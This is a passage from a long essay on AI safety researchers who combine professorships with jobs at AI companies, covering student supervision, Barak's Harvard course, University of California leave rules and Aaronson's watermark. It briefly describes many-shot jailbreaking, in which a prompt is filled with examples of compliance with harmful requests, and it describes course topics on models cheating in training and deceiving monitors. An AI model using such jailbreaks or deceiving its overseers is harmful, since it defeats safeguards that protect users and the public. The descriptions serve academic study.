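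These findings conflict less than they seem to. Yue measures citations per published paper, not how many papers a person writes. A researcher can publish half as much and still have each AI paper do better, which is roughly what Miserocchi and colleagues found. Most of Yue's researchers also had two affiliations for only one year, so his comparison could capture the temporary rise that Jurowetzki and colleagues describe but miss the end of it.

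The studies also cover largely different people. Jurowetzki and colleagues assigned each researcher to a university or a company according to where most of that year's papers came from, which filters out many short or part-time company posts. The studies still disagree somewhat about impact. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports a fall, while Miserocchi and colleagues report more highly cited AI papers. Both could be right if people at companies write more highly cited papers and also more papers that nobody cites. Miserocchi and colleagues did find that people at companies were about 10 percentage points less likely to produce any cited work.

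Yue's study is the most relevant for a university deciding whether to approve a dual appointment, but it does not separate professors who split their week between the university and a company from those on full leave. It also leaves out effects on students, such as the fall in student start-ups that Gofman and Jin found after AI professors left for industry.

### What the data miss about safety

Citations are a poor measure of safety research. A test that leads a company to delay a dangerous model may interest only a few specialists, while a method for making models cheaper, such as distillation, can receive thousands of citations without making anything safer. Citations also depend partly on who is reading. Yue found an advantage of about 61% in citations from papers with substantial company authorship, compared with 11% in citations from other papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher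 Citation Impact* (2025) likewise reports that such papers are more insular and favour recent work.

The subject labels are also too coarse to distinguish safety research from other AI research. A paper on detecting deception in language models and a paper on making them better at selling things would both count as computer science. If professors moved from safety research to commercial work of this kind after joining a company, Yue's measure of topics would show no change.

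The data leave out unpublished research. Yue acknowledges that companies block some papers, but argues that this is unlikely to explain the citation advantage, because a company would suppress work that hurts its business, whatever its scientific quality. That is a reasonable defence of his estimate, but such suppression is a problem for safety research, where a finding that hurts the business may be the most useful one. The Becker Friedman Institute study of 42,000 AI researchers also found that those who move to industry publish less but patent more, so some of the missing work becomes company property.

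The citation advantage was larger for papers published after 2010, at about 19%, so it was growing towards the end of the period Yue could measure. Since then, companies have gained far more computing power and become much more secretive, and Yue's model would need new data to show which change matters more. The citation counts cover papers published up to 2017, four years before Anthropic existed, and OpenAI is not among the 25 companies that appear most often in his sample.

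## Teaching and supervising from inside a company: Roger Grosse, Sam Bowman and Boaz Barak

Three AI safety researchers' careers provide some evidence about whether professors with company posts give their students enough time, which citation counts do not measure. Roger Grosse is an associate professor at the University of Toronto and a member of technical staff at Anthropic, the company's ordinary title for researchers and engineers. Sam Bowman is on long-term leave from New York University to work at Anthropic. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, works part time on alignment at OpenAI. The best evidence concerns a course that Barak taught in 2025, because his students assessed it at length. It is harder to tell how the three men's doctoral students fared.

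### The terms of the three posts

Barak first went to OpenAI on leave from Harvard in the spring of 2024, according to The Harvard Crimson. Since autumn 2025, he has worked part time at both, according to his website, and his Harvard post is a Catalyst Professorship. Harvard's *Catalyst Professorship fosters collaboration with the private sector* (2026) describes it as a role for exceptionally distinguished senior professors who want to work in industry "while maintaining their teaching commitments". The university created the role in 2024 and has appointed three people to it. The other two are Doug Melton, a stem cell scientist who also works for Vertex Pharmaceuticals, and Michael Brenner, an applied mathematician who also works for Google Research.

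Harvard gives no percentage for any of them. But it lets ordinary professors spend 20% of their effort on outside work, so a part-time post presumably means Barak spends more than a day a week at OpenAI. He has also kept some administrative work. Harvard SEAS's *Boaz Barak* lists him as co-director of undergraduate studies in the spring.

Grosse's arrangement is less clear. In a January article for the University of Toronto, Goldberg (2026) says that he "divides his time between Toronto and Silicon Valley" as a member of Anthropic's alignment team. That same month, the Vector Institute's *Roger Grosse* listed him as "On leave" from the Toronto AI research institute, which he helped to found. The label was gone by June 2026. Neither version of the page gives dates for the leave, and the January version still called him an assistant professor, so the label might have been out of date too. He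 could also have been on leave from Vector but not from the university, which is a separate organisation. Grosse's own web page lists both jobs in the present tense and does not mention a leave. He clearly has a dual appointment, and Goldberg's description suggests that he works in both jobs concurrently, but none of these pages gives the percentage of his time spent on each.

Bowman's position is simpler on paper, since his leave means that he owes NYU no hours at all.

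### How many students fit into a day

Suppose a professor works a 40-hour week and gives 20% of it to the university, as LeCun did at NYU. That is 8 hours. Each week she meets each of her six doctoral students for an hour and holds a 90-minute group meeting, which leaves her half an hour to read drafts, write references and answer email. If she gave the university 50% of her week instead, she would have 20 hours, and 12.5 would be left after the same meetings. Multiplying her university time by 2.5 would therefore give her 25 times as much time outside meetings.

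Teaching has to fit into the remaining time. Barak's course met once a week for 2.75 hours. With one office hour and an assumed five hours of preparation, a course like that takes 8.75 hours a week.

| Share of a 40-hour week at the university | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours available | 8 | 20 | 40 |
| Left after meetings with six students | 0.5 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| Left after one course as well | −8.25 | 3.75 | 23.75 |

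With a 20% university post, the professor would not quite have time to teach this course, even if she had no doctoral students. With a 50% post, she can teach it and supervise her students, but has less than four hours a week left for drafts, committees, grant applications and her own research.

Many professors work more than 40 hours a week. In a 60-hour week, 20% is 12 hours, which leaves 4.5 after the meetings. The extra hours only help the students if the university gets its share of them, and a company with a model to release will probably want them too. Co-advising helps more reliably. If each of the six students has a second adviser and sees the professor every other week, her meetings take 4.5 hours instead of 7.5.

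An hour per student is a modest assumption. MATS pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors, and its page *Roger Grosse* lists one to two hours of individual meetings a week as his mentoring style. Six doctoral students at two hours each, plus the group meeting, would take 13.5 hours a week. That is impossible at 20%, and at 50% it leaves too little time for the course.

The University of Toronto (2024) scheduled Grosse's early 2024 graduate course on alignment for nearly three hours on Monday mornings, with an office hour on Fridays, both on campus. By that summer, the university described him as working at Anthropic. If he kept to this timetable, he would have spent most of the term in Toronto, though he could have worked remotely for a California company. The class and office hour alone would have taken up nearly half of a one-day-a-week post, so he was probably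 giving the university more than one day a week, at least during that term.

### New students and existing students

Bowman's Alignment Research Group at NYU was active from 2022 to 2024. He announced that he would take no new research students, visitors or staff for the academic years 2023–24 and 2024–25, and suggested that applicants contact other faculty and senior researchers in the group.

That was fair to applicants, who could still choose another adviser, but it could not help current students, such as someone who began a doctorate in autumn 2021 and would have finished the third year in 2024. Handing students over to a colleague is easier, though, at a place like NYU, where several people worked on related problems, than in a department with one safety researcher.

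Barak says on his website that he is not looking for students or postdoctoral researchers to advise on his own, but might co-advise. The page, parts of which seem to date from 2025, lists four current doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers. He has co-advised before, as four of the eleven former students he lists had a second adviser. A second adviser protects a student when the other is absent, and gives the student someone to ask whether a suggestion is good for the thesis or mainly of interest to OpenAI. But the second adviser has to find the time, and if several professors in a department work on these terms, their full-time colleagues end up doing more of the supervision.

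Grosse has told applicants that he is taking new graduate students but not postdoctoral researchers, and that he likes supervising excellent undergraduates. His notice is undated, so it is weak evidence about any particular year, but it does show that a professor with a company job may still be taking students.

Cem Anil finished a PhD at Toronto under Grosse and Geoffrey Hinton and became a research scientist on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where Grosse also works. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) has 34 authors, including Anil, who is listed first, and Bowman. The Vector Institute lists it among Grosse's publications. The paper describes a way to get past a model's safety training by filling a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

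This looks like a good outcome for Anil, who moved from a doctorate to a leading safety team and worked there on a serious weakness in current models. His move also fits the worry that companies use shared professors to recruit. It is impossible to judge from one career how much the connection mattered, and a student of Grosse and Hinton would have had good offers anyway.

### What Barak taught

Recht and his co-authors argued in 2018 that shared posts harm students. They did not have to consider subjects that a university might otherwise have nobody to teach. In *About This Course* (2024), Grosse estimated that his was only the fifth regular alignment course at a major university, and that all but one of the others had started in the previous six months. About half of the course covered idealised models of very powerful AI that one can prove things about, and the other half covered practical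 methods for language models. He warned students that many of the topics had never been taught in such a course before.

Barak's CS 2881R was Harvard's first AI safety course, according to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* by Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant. It drew 274 expressions of interest. To get in, students had to reproduce a result on emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Harvard's records show 65 students in the class.

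The course had 13 lectures between September and December 2025. They covered how companies train language models, how attackers get past a model's safeguards, how models can cheat in training or deceive the people monitoring them, and how researchers try to understand what happens inside a model. Barak also gave a lecture on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and others on economic effects, emotional reliance on chatbots, and military and surveillance uses. In most weeks a group of students presented a small experiment on the topic. Everybody had to reproduce one of five suggested papers with a small change, then write a research paper of five to ten pages and present a poster. Barak arranged reimbursement of about $50 per group for the shorter project and $500 for the final one, though most students spent much less.

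Barak (2025) told students about his other job in the syllabus for *CS 2881R*. He said the course would discuss models from several companies and encouraged students to use them. Students who felt uneasy about the conflict of interest could contact him, the other staff or the administration of Harvard's engineering school. He also wrote that he would count it a great success if graduates worked on AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. That remark goes slightly against OpenAI's interests, so it is more convincing than a general promise to be fair. Being able to contact the administration also matters, because students may not want to raise the problem with the person who grades their work.

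A few weeks into the course, Barak wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025) that there was "obviously a potential conflict of interest". He was trying to find a range of speakers, but he knew more people at OpenAI, was better at guessing who there would suit the class, and was more familiar with its methods. He was not sure how well he was handling the problem and expected to find out from the students.

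Barak's speakers were fairly balanced between companies. The syllabus named ten guests: four from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, one from Google DeepMind, and one each from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which study AI risks and do not build large models. Barak had also confirmed Joel Becker of the independent evaluator METR. The required reading for the lecture on training was two papers from OpenAI, two from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one from Anthropic.

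So students heard plenty from OpenAI's rivals, but eight of the ten guests in the syllabus worked for companies racing to build the most capable models. The imbalance was greatest on topics where a company's interests and the public's are most likely to differ. The only guest the syllabus named for content policies worked on product policy at OpenAI, and the only one it named for economic effects was OpenAI's chief economist. A lecturer with no company job might well have invited the same people, who know a lot about their subjects, but would have had less reason to wonder whether the choice was too convenient.

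Two readers of Rinberg's account raised more basic concerns. One pointed out that OpenAI openly wants to develop AI capable of recursive self-improvement, which this reader considered extremely dangerous, and feared that courses like Barak's would dismiss such concerns and focus on short-term harms that embarrass companies. The syllabus doesn't support that fear, since it had whole lectures on recursive self-improvement and on scheming by AI systems. The other reader didn't mind a teacher from OpenAI, as long as he told students that many reasonable people consider the AI companies highly irresponsible. This reader worried more that people who are very concerned about AI risk rarely get the chance to teach such a course. The syllabus doesn't answer that concern, because two lecturers can assign the same readings on recursive self-improvement and leave students with opposite impressions of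 whether anyone should attempt it.

Barak taught the course again in autumn 2026. The speakers included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who became a prominent critic of the company, and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, who gave the lecture on economics (Barak, 2026). Both economists built their reputations at universities.

### How students rated it

Harvard (2025) collected evaluations from 44 of the 65 students, though fewer answered each question. These are some of the average scores, out of five.

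| Question | Answers | Barak's course | Department average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Course overall | 35 | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Instructor overall | 29 | 4.55 | 4.40 |
| Generates enthusiasm | 28 | 4.75 | 4.51 |
| Accessible outside class | 24 | 4.04 | 4.27 |
| Gives useful feedback | 16 | 3.94 | 4.37 |

Barak scored above average on enthusiasm and below average on access and feedback, which is roughly what one would expect from a well-connected professor with too little time. But the two low scores come from few students, whose ratings varied widely, and gaps of that size could easily be due to chance. The high score for the course as a whole is much less likely to be due to chance.

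The comments are similarly mixed. One student thought Barak seemed "pretty checked-out from about halfway through the semester onwards", with few office hours and readings that changed less than a week before class. Another recommended the office hours, describing them as relaxed and full of interesting discussion. One called him the best lecturer they had ever had. It was the course's first year, and some of the complaints, such as late project instructions, are common about new courses whoever teaches them.

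The critics and the staff agree that people other than Barak did much of the work. Several students singled out one teaching fellow, and Rinberg writes that most project groups met with him, so he had to limit meetings strictly to 30 minutes. He thinks the course depended on staff who were willing to spend a lot of time on it. Natalie Abreu, one of the other three teaching fellows, was also one of Barak's doctoral students. A professor who is short of time can often still offer a good course, but junior researchers may have less time for their own work as a result. Full-time professors rely on teaching assistants too, so the dual appointment explains only part of this, and nobody outside the course can say how much.

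The most serious criticism came from a student who wrote that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel", although much of that work is speculative, and that students had too few chances to question guests. The student also complained that Barak discouraged controversy by putting almost every class on YouTube. This view was not typical, as 27 of the 29 students who answered felt comfortable expressing opinions on controversial topics. But Rinberg also ran a separate anonymous survey with 21 responses, and his summary of the feedback mentions a "reasonably strong desire" for more time to challenge speakers and contested claims. These findings are compatible, because students can feel free to disagree and still have little time to do so after a three-hour class with two famous guests.

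Anyone who suspects that Barak favours OpenAI can check by watching the public recordings of his lectures, which is rarely possible with a university course.

All of this testimony is about a single course. A student can enjoy three hours a week with a brilliant, busy lecturer but would still be badly off with that person as their only thesis adviser.

### Contacts, jobs and shared lecture notes

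The students valued the contacts most. They often mentioned the guest lecturers, and one said the class gave a sense of the conversations inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Jay Chooi, an undergraduate who helps run a student AI safety group at Harvard, took the course partly because Barak is "an industry expert in AI safety", as he explains in a class blog post written with Siwek and Wang. Of the 32 students who answered Harvard's question about their plans, 18 said the course had affected their future studies or job "quite a bit" or "very much so".

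Rinberg thinks a similar course could work well without famous guests. He may be right about the learning, but a well-known researcher who has seen a student's project can also help the student get a job. Bowman has told job candidates that he can refer people to Anthropic only if he has worked with them directly for several months, and that he generally can't give advice before interviews. This is a sensible rule for an employee who gets many requests, but it means that a student in his group could get a referral from him that an equally good student elsewhere could not.

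Some of the benefit reaches people outside the professors' own universities. MATS fellows do not need to be Toronto students to work with Grosse. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course for 2026–27, recommends Grosse's and Barak's lecture notes. If more universities teach from these notes, students will depend less on having a professor with a company job, and they will also learn the subject as two people employed by Anthropic and OpenAI have organised it.

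### Secrecy and the choice of topics

During a past internship at Google, Bowman and Luke Vilnis wrote a paper on applying variational autoencoders, a type of neural network, to language. They could not take any code or data with them when the internship ended, so Bowman refers people who ask for help with the method to later papers by others, or to some notes that Vilnis may share.

The same restriction is more awkward between an adviser and a student. Suppose a student proposes a way of detecting deception in language models, and her adviser has watched a company team try it and fail. He may not be allowed to tell her. If he says nothing, she spends a year on the idea. If he discourages her without giving the reason, she avoids losing the year but cannot learn from the failure or judge whether her version would have worked. She also can't tell whether his doubts are scientific or reflect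 his employer's preferences. A full-time professor has biases too, but can usually explain them.

It is hard to tell whether company jobs steer students' topics, because companies hire professors who already work on what the companies want. At Anthropic, Grosse works on training data attribution, which tries to trace a model's behaviour back to the examples that caused it. His MATS project is on the same subject, and the first research question on his university page is how to find the training examples responsible for a surprising behaviour. He seems to have brought much of this topic to Anthropic, rather than carrying it from the company into his university. The Vector Institute lists papers of his from 2017 and 2018, before Anthropic existed, on the mathematics of training neural networks, and some of the same mathematics underlies the attribution methods.

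His university funding also gives him some independence. In 2024 he and David Duvenaud, a Toronto colleague who was then also at Anthropic, received five-year chairs at the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which was founded with a gift from the business leaders Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman. The institute announced the appointments in *SRI leadership team welcomes David Lie, David Duvenaud, Roger Grosse* (2024). CIFAR's *Roger Grosse* lists a chair under Canada's national AI strategy, which began in 2017 and which CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, renewed in 2023. He also has a 2024 fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. According to its *Roger Grosse*, the fellowship supports work on detecting what a stage of training has changed in a model, and on estimating how likely the model is to do something rare and dangerous. Barak lists private foundations,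 US government agencies, a Harvard institute and Oracle Labs as his funders, but not OpenAI.

Unlike the doctoral students Facebook's programme supported, a student funded by a Canadian research chair can study something of no use to the adviser's company. Grosse says in the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute* that academia is good for fundamental research that "might not be directly on a company's critical path". But the adviser's interests probably influence a student more than the source of the stipend does, because he suggests the projects and knows some subjects much better than others.

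A company might also benefit from having an employee who teaches, because ideas can move from the students to the company. In one of Barak's classes, students wrote their own model specs, which are documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Barak said afterward that the discussion might inform his thinking about future changes to the model spec that OpenAI publishes for its own models.

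The course gave Rinberg a clearer view of what a university can add. Many safety papers, he writes, amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and academics can find out when the thing stops working. The assignments trained students to do this by having them reproduce a published result and then vary the prompts, the model or the data. For their final project, Chooi and three other students studied subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's hidden traits, such as a fondness for owls, from training data that seem unrelated, such as lists of numbers. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) describes how they looked for the mechanism behind the effect.

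## Anca Dragan at Google DeepMind and the University of California's rules

Anca Dragan is an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, on leave to head AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Earlier, while an assistant professor, she worked for Waymo, a self-driving-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The University of California publishes its rules on outside work and leave, so anyone can work out a professor's obligations to the university in either case.

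### From Berkeley to Google DeepMind

Dragan announced her move in December 2023, in a talk to alignment researchers. In the transcript, *Optimized Misalignment* (2023), she said she had been a professor at Berkeley for eight years, and that AI was becoming capable enough for her to work on alignment in industry as well. "So I'm taking a leave," she said. Her new job covered everything from current generative models to long-term risks. She mentioned that a couple of her students were still in her Berkeley laboratory, but did not say how much time she would keep for them.

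She also invited people who wanted to work on alignment in the San Francisco Bay Area to get in touch, because Google DeepMind was building up its group there. Then she put on what she called her "Berkeley hat" and presented her university research. She was open about the change of role, but a doctoral student in the audience would still have heard a job pitch and a professor's research talk from the same person within a few minutes.

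The research was about how a machine can learn what a person wants. The machine cannot observe the person's goals directly, so it infers them from what the person does or says. To do this, it needs a model of how people behave, and the usual model assumes that they mostly choose what is best for them but make some random mistakes. Dragan called this assumption useful but "completely wrong". Her group had found that a small error in the model, in just the wrong place, can make the machine's estimate of the goal catastrophically wrong. They had also found a condition under which a better model of people guarantees a better estimate, though she thought real human behaviour probably doesn't quite meet it.

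Companies that train chatbots on human feedback face the same problem, so Dragan, like Roger Grosse, seems to have kept her research subject when she took a company post. In the abstract of her July 2025 talk, *What to optimize for*, she traced her interest in choosing goals for machines from her doctoral work on robot arms, through her Berkeley laboratory and Waymo, to Google's Gemini model.

According to *Anca Dragan*, a biography from her time as an assistant professor, Dragan ran her Berkeley laboratory while working as a staff research scientist at Waymo, where she advised the team responsible for predicting other road users' behavior and planning the car's movements. The biography doesn't give the number of days she spent at Waymo.

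Her laboratory, InterACT, still exists, at least formally. In a biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, Dragan says she is on leave from Berkeley but also writes "I run the InterACT Lab". CITRIS, a University of California research institute, also describes her as running it. Neither page has a date, and the fact that she runs the laboratory would not show how many students it has.

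The only evidence about Dragan's students is indirect. In June 2026, BAIR, the Berkeley AI research laboratory that she helped to found, published profiles of 37 doctoral graduates, and none lists her as an adviser (BAIR, 2026). Her students may have finished earlier or changed advisers, or they may still be working on their degrees or be missing from the list. Three of the graduates list Jitendra Malik, who was spending most of his time at Facebook in 2018, and two of those three had a second adviser. Another, Niklas Lauffer, worked on AI safety under Stuart Russell and Sanjit Seshia, so Dragan was not the only person at Berkeley who could supervise the subject.

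### One day a week for a company

The University of California's main rule on outside work is section 025 of its Academic Personnel Manual, usually called APM-025. The version in force when Dragan announced her leave, *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Activities of Faculty Members* (2020), sorts professional activities into three categories by how likely they are to interfere with university work.

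Category I covers the most demanding activities, including outside employment, research at an outside organisation, founding a company and holding a managerial position. A professor needs the chancellor's written approval before starting any of these. Approval generally lasts a year, though the chancellor can grant up to five. Category II covers shorter commitments such as consulting, which a professor must report each year but can begin without approval. Category III covers ordinary academic activities such as reviewing papers and speaking at conferences, which need neither approval nor a report.

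Suppose a professor works on alignment for an AI company every Friday. If she only gives advice, she is a consultant, and the work falls into Category II. If she does research there, it falls into Category I, even if her contract calls her a consultant, because the stricter category applies to any activity that fits both. Dragan's title at Waymo suggests that she was an employee, and a job of that kind would need the university's advance approval. Serving on a company's board of directors falls into Category II, so a professor could join an AI company's board without that approval, but would need it for even a junior research job there.

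Professors on nine-month academic appointments may spend up to 39 days a year on Category I and II activities combined, and those on year-round appointments may spend up to 48. UC Merced's *An Overview of APM 025 Conflict of Commitment and Related Policies* converts these limits to 312 and 384 hours. Merced tells professors to report no more than eight hours for any one day, so a twelve-hour day counts as eight hours toward the limit.

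The 39-day limit on outside work covers only the academic year. In the summer, professors can do unlimited outside work unless they draw extra university pay, in which case the limit is one day a week. If the academic year lasts 39 weeks and the summer 13, the limit allows a fifth of weekdays during the academic year. A professor who takes no summer pay can also work for a company on all 65 summer weekdays, which brings the total to 104 of the year's 260 weekdays, or 40%. This may suit students because they know when their adviser will be away, but one who wants to finish a thesis in August could have difficulty.

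During the academic year, the professor must keep a significant presence on campus, teach her classes, hold office hours and be accessible to students. These duties probably matter more to a doctoral student than the limit in days, but they are vague, and the department chair must enforce them against a colleague. The chair relies mainly on the professor's own annual report.

A professor who teaches, grades or supervises a student needs the chair's written approval before involving that student in outside work, paid or unpaid. The student's part in that work must not help or hurt the professor's assessment of the student elsewhere. If the Friday researcher wants her doctoral student to help with an experiment at the company, the chair must agree first, and she may not hold it against the student if he prefers to work on his thesis. But once the chancellor has approved her own research at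 the company, she can spend Friday on the experiment instead of reading his draft, and he must then rely on her general duty to be accessible.

### Part-time professors

If the professor reduces her university post to 50%, her allowance during university hours falls to 19.5 days, but she can use the other half of the week as she likes. She still needs approval for Category I work and has to file reports.

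APM-025 does not require advance approval or annual reporting from faculty whose university appointments are below 50%. The typical Facebook arrangement of 2018, with 80% of the week at the company and 20% at the university, would be exempt from both. This is partly reasonable, because a university that pays for one day a week has a weaker claim on the other four. But it means that the professors who work most for a company have to report least about that work, even though their students have at least as much reason as other students to want to know about it.

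Some safeguards still apply to professors with posts below 50%. UCLA's *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Professional Activities* requires them to get the chair's permission before involving a student. According to UC Merced, the university's policies on intellectual property and conflicts of interest apply at any percentage. The university must also agree to the smaller post, and could attach conditions when it does.

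The University of California is more permissive about split posts than the University of Texas at Austin, which grants two-year approvals and requires signed mentoring plans. California's policy, APM-025, requires no mentoring plan, and it protects students better from being drawn into a professor's company work than from being neglected.

### Full leave

A separate rule, the University of California's *Leaves of Absence/Other Leaves Without Pay* (2025), or APM-759, governs most unpaid leave of the kind a professor would take to join a company. The university may grant leave for "good cause", such as work for a non-profit organisation, entrepreneurship or professional development. The examples don't include a salaried job at a large technology company, but the list is open-ended. When the leave involves an outside organisation, the university may approve it if it will improve the professor's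 contribution after returning.

That case is easy to make for an alignment researcher. A professor who has worked on Gemini will know things about training large models that she could not have learned on campus. She may not be able to pass all of it on after her return, because she must still keep the company's secrets.

Each period of leave lasts at most a year and generally ends by 30 June. The university can renew it for up to a year at a time, "but not indefinitely". Normally, only tenured professors and others with similar job security can take more than a year of leave. If Dragan's leave began around the end of 2023 and has continued on these terms, its first period would normally have ended in June 2024, and by December 2026 she would be on her third renewal.

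APM-759 doesn't limit the number of renewals. Texas at Austin's written policy is stricter, even about a second year. In California the chancellor decides, and must consider the effect on the department's teaching, research and service. A department can therefore point out each year that nobody is teaching the alignment course or supervising the remaining students. It may hesitate if a refusal would probably make the professor resign.

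A professor on unpaid leave remains a university employee and must follow many of the university's rules. The table compares Dragan's position with that of a full-time professor who spends one day a week as a company employee.

| Rule | One day a week as an employee | Full unpaid leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advance approval | Required | Required |
| Limit on outside days | 39 or 48 a year | None |
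| Presence on campus and office hours | Required | Not during the leave |
| Annual report of outside work | Required | Required |
| Chair's approval before involving a student | Required | Required |
| Intellectual property and conflict-of-interest policies | Apply | Apply |
| Duration | Approval for up to five years at a time | Up to a year at a time, renewable |

So the limit on outside days doesn't apply to a professor on leave, which makes sense because she could hardly work full time for Google within 39 days. But she also gives up the duties that bring her into contact with students, and a doctoral student in his fourth year still needs an adviser. APM-759 covers how the department hires temporary staff to do the professor's work. It doesn't require the department to find her students another adviser, although a good department will.

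Approval also means less than it appears to in the table. UC Santa Barbara's *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Professional Activities* (2019) requires approval for Category I work even during unpaid leave. At UCLA, approval of the leave normally counts as approval of the work, as long as the professor does what the request described. The same decision then covers both whether the department can spare her and whether the outside job is acceptable, and the discussion could easily be only about the first.

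Santa Barbara treats these annual reports as open to public inspection. If Berkeley does the same, a student or journalist could ask to see what a professor on leave had declared, instead of guessing from the wording of a biography.

### Who owns an idea

A professor on leave must comply with both the university's intellectual property policies and her company contract. APM-759 does not cover conflicts between the two.

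Suppose a professor on leave at a company visits campus for a group meeting, where she and her student think of a new way to detect deception in language models. She is still a university employee, the student is working on a university thesis, and the company may be working on the same problem. If she tries the idea on the company's computers the next morning, both employers might claim it. The sensible precaution is to agree in advance which subjects belong to which employer, but this is harder for a safety researcher than for most professors, because her students probably chose her for the same expertise the company is paying for.

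The same difficulty can arise more often for the one-day employee, since she moves between the two jobs every week. UCLA counts an outside institution's claim on the resulting intellectual property as one sign that research belongs in Category I and needs approval, which at least lets the university ask about ownership before the work starts. Neither professor may use university resources for private gain, so they generally couldn't run the company's experiment on the university laboratory's processors.

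### What changed in 2024

The university rewrote APM-025 out of concern about foreign governments, shortly before AI companies began recruiting its professors in larger numbers. An internal audit in 2021 had recommended tighter control of foreign activities. Many people opposed the first draft because they thought it would damage research and academic freedom. The University of California's *Second Systemwide Review of Proposed Revisions to Academic Personnel Manual Section 025* (2022) proposed that Category I cover outside activities whether or not they related to the professor's expertise. Officials dropped this proposal too after more objections.

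The final version took effect in July 2024. It states explicitly that professors need approval for appointments at other institutions and for foreign talent-recruitment programmes, according to the University of California's *Issuance of Revisions to Academic Personnel Manual Section 025* (2023). The main changes do not affect the limits on outside days or the treatment of leave.

One change that does matter for AI research is that compensation for outside work now includes support in kind, such as equipment, laboratory space, or employees and students paid for by an outside source. If a company supplies a professor's laboratory with processors in return for her time, it is therefore compensating her, and she must report it. The examples don't mention cloud computing credits, but it would be odd to treat rented processors differently from physical ones delivered to the laboratory. A gift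 doesn't count if the giver expects nothing in return, but that can be disputed, because a company that helps a leading safety laboratory may expect goodwill without asking for it.

### What the rules cannot reach

APM-025 counts stock and stock options (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) as compensation. But it covers only conflicts of commitment and explicitly leaves conflicts of interest to other policies. This limit matters most after the professor returns to the university.

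Suppose a professor spends two years at an AI company and returns with options worth $2 million. Her annual reports under APM-025 cover outside activities in the previous twelve months, so by her second full year back she has no company work to report, although she may still own all the options. If she then publishes a foundation-funded evaluation of the company's newest model, her conflict of interest is as large as ever, even though her conflict of commitment ended when she returned to campus.

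Other university policies might or might not cover this. One that UC Merced lists deals with professors' financial interests in the private sponsors of their research, but here the sponsor is a foundation. UCLA says a conflict of interest arises when a professor makes or influences a decision about university resources and has a stake in the outcome. Publishing a judgement that a model is safe enough to release doesn't obviously fit that description, nor does advising a legislator. The foundation or the journal may ask about her shares, and she can disclose them without being asked.

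The size of the stake matters too. One critical paper would hardly move the share price of a company as large as Alphabet, and a professor can easily sell publicly traded shares. Options in a smaller private company are usually harder to sell, and bad news about its only important model could make them worthless. A university could ask returning professors to sell what they can, or to stay out of evaluations of their former employer for a few years. In AI safety, the second remedy would often exclude the people who know most about a company's models, because they have worked there.

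The university also has no control over Google DeepMind's internal review of its researchers' papers. If the company holds back a professor's paper during her leave, the university can't release it, and academic freedom at Berkeley is of little use to her until she has work she is allowed to share.

The university cannot make a professor return from leave. APM-759 justifies leave by what the professor will later contribute, but does not require the professor to return for a minimum period. At UC Riverside, a professor who stays away for 30 days or more after an approved leave expires is presumed to have resigned, which deters only those who still want the university job.

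## Scott Aaronson at OpenAI and what companies let professors publish

Scott Aaronson went on leave from the University of Texas at Austin in June 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI, and he returned in 2024. He is a theoretical computer scientist who has spent most of his career on quantum computing. Before he started, he wrote in *OpenAI!*, a post on his blog, that he planned to be away for one year and to work mostly from home in Texas. He would keep 30% of his time for running the university's Quantum Information Center and for his students and postdoctoral researchers.

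That is 12 hours of a 40-hour week, so Aaronson kept more time for his university while on leave than Yann LeCun did when he split his week between NYU and Facebook. Those hours did not include teaching. When a reader who had been looking forward to his course on quantum information asked whether he would still give it, Aaronson apologised and said he would not. He said the students counting on the course had made him hesitate more than anything else.

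Scott Aaronson's time at OpenAI grew from one year to two. In April 2023, when Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast, he was still spending "a year" there as a visiting scientist. By January 2024, he told The Texas Orator (2024), a student publication, that he was on leave for "a couple of years".

Aaronson seems to have been free to choose his research. Jan Leike of OpenAI recruited him after reading a comment on the blog, in which Aaronson said he would work on alignment if he found a technical question he had an unusual angle on. He arrived without a project. In weekly calls, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, encouraged him to continue whatever he was doing, but mainly wanted to know the mathematical definition of goodness.

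OpenAI limited what Aaronson could say. He had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and he told his readers to expect general thoughts about safety but no proprietary information. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he told students in November 2022 that he could not discuss what the newest systems were able to do, but that OpenAI was "very happy for me to talk about AI safety". He posted the transcript two days before ChatGPT came out. The two subjects overlap, since the danger of a system depends partly on what it can do, and Aaronson knew more about the next few months than he could tell the students.

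Aaronson himself also asked whether OpenAI had hired him only so that it could say he was working on the problem. He admitted that he could not prove otherwise and said that people would have to judge by his work. The best-known part of that work is a watermark for text.

### How the watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Models in 2022 had about 100,000 tokens to choose from. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the company's server picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson changed only how the server picks the token.

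For each candidate token, the server feeds the candidate, the few tokens before it and a secret key into a pseudorandom function. This produces a number r between 0 and 1 that looks random to anybody without the key but always comes out the same for somebody who has it. If the model gave the candidate probability p, the server calculates r^(1/p), and it chooses the token with the largest result. Suppose that there are only two candidates:

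| Candidate | p | r | r^(1/p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

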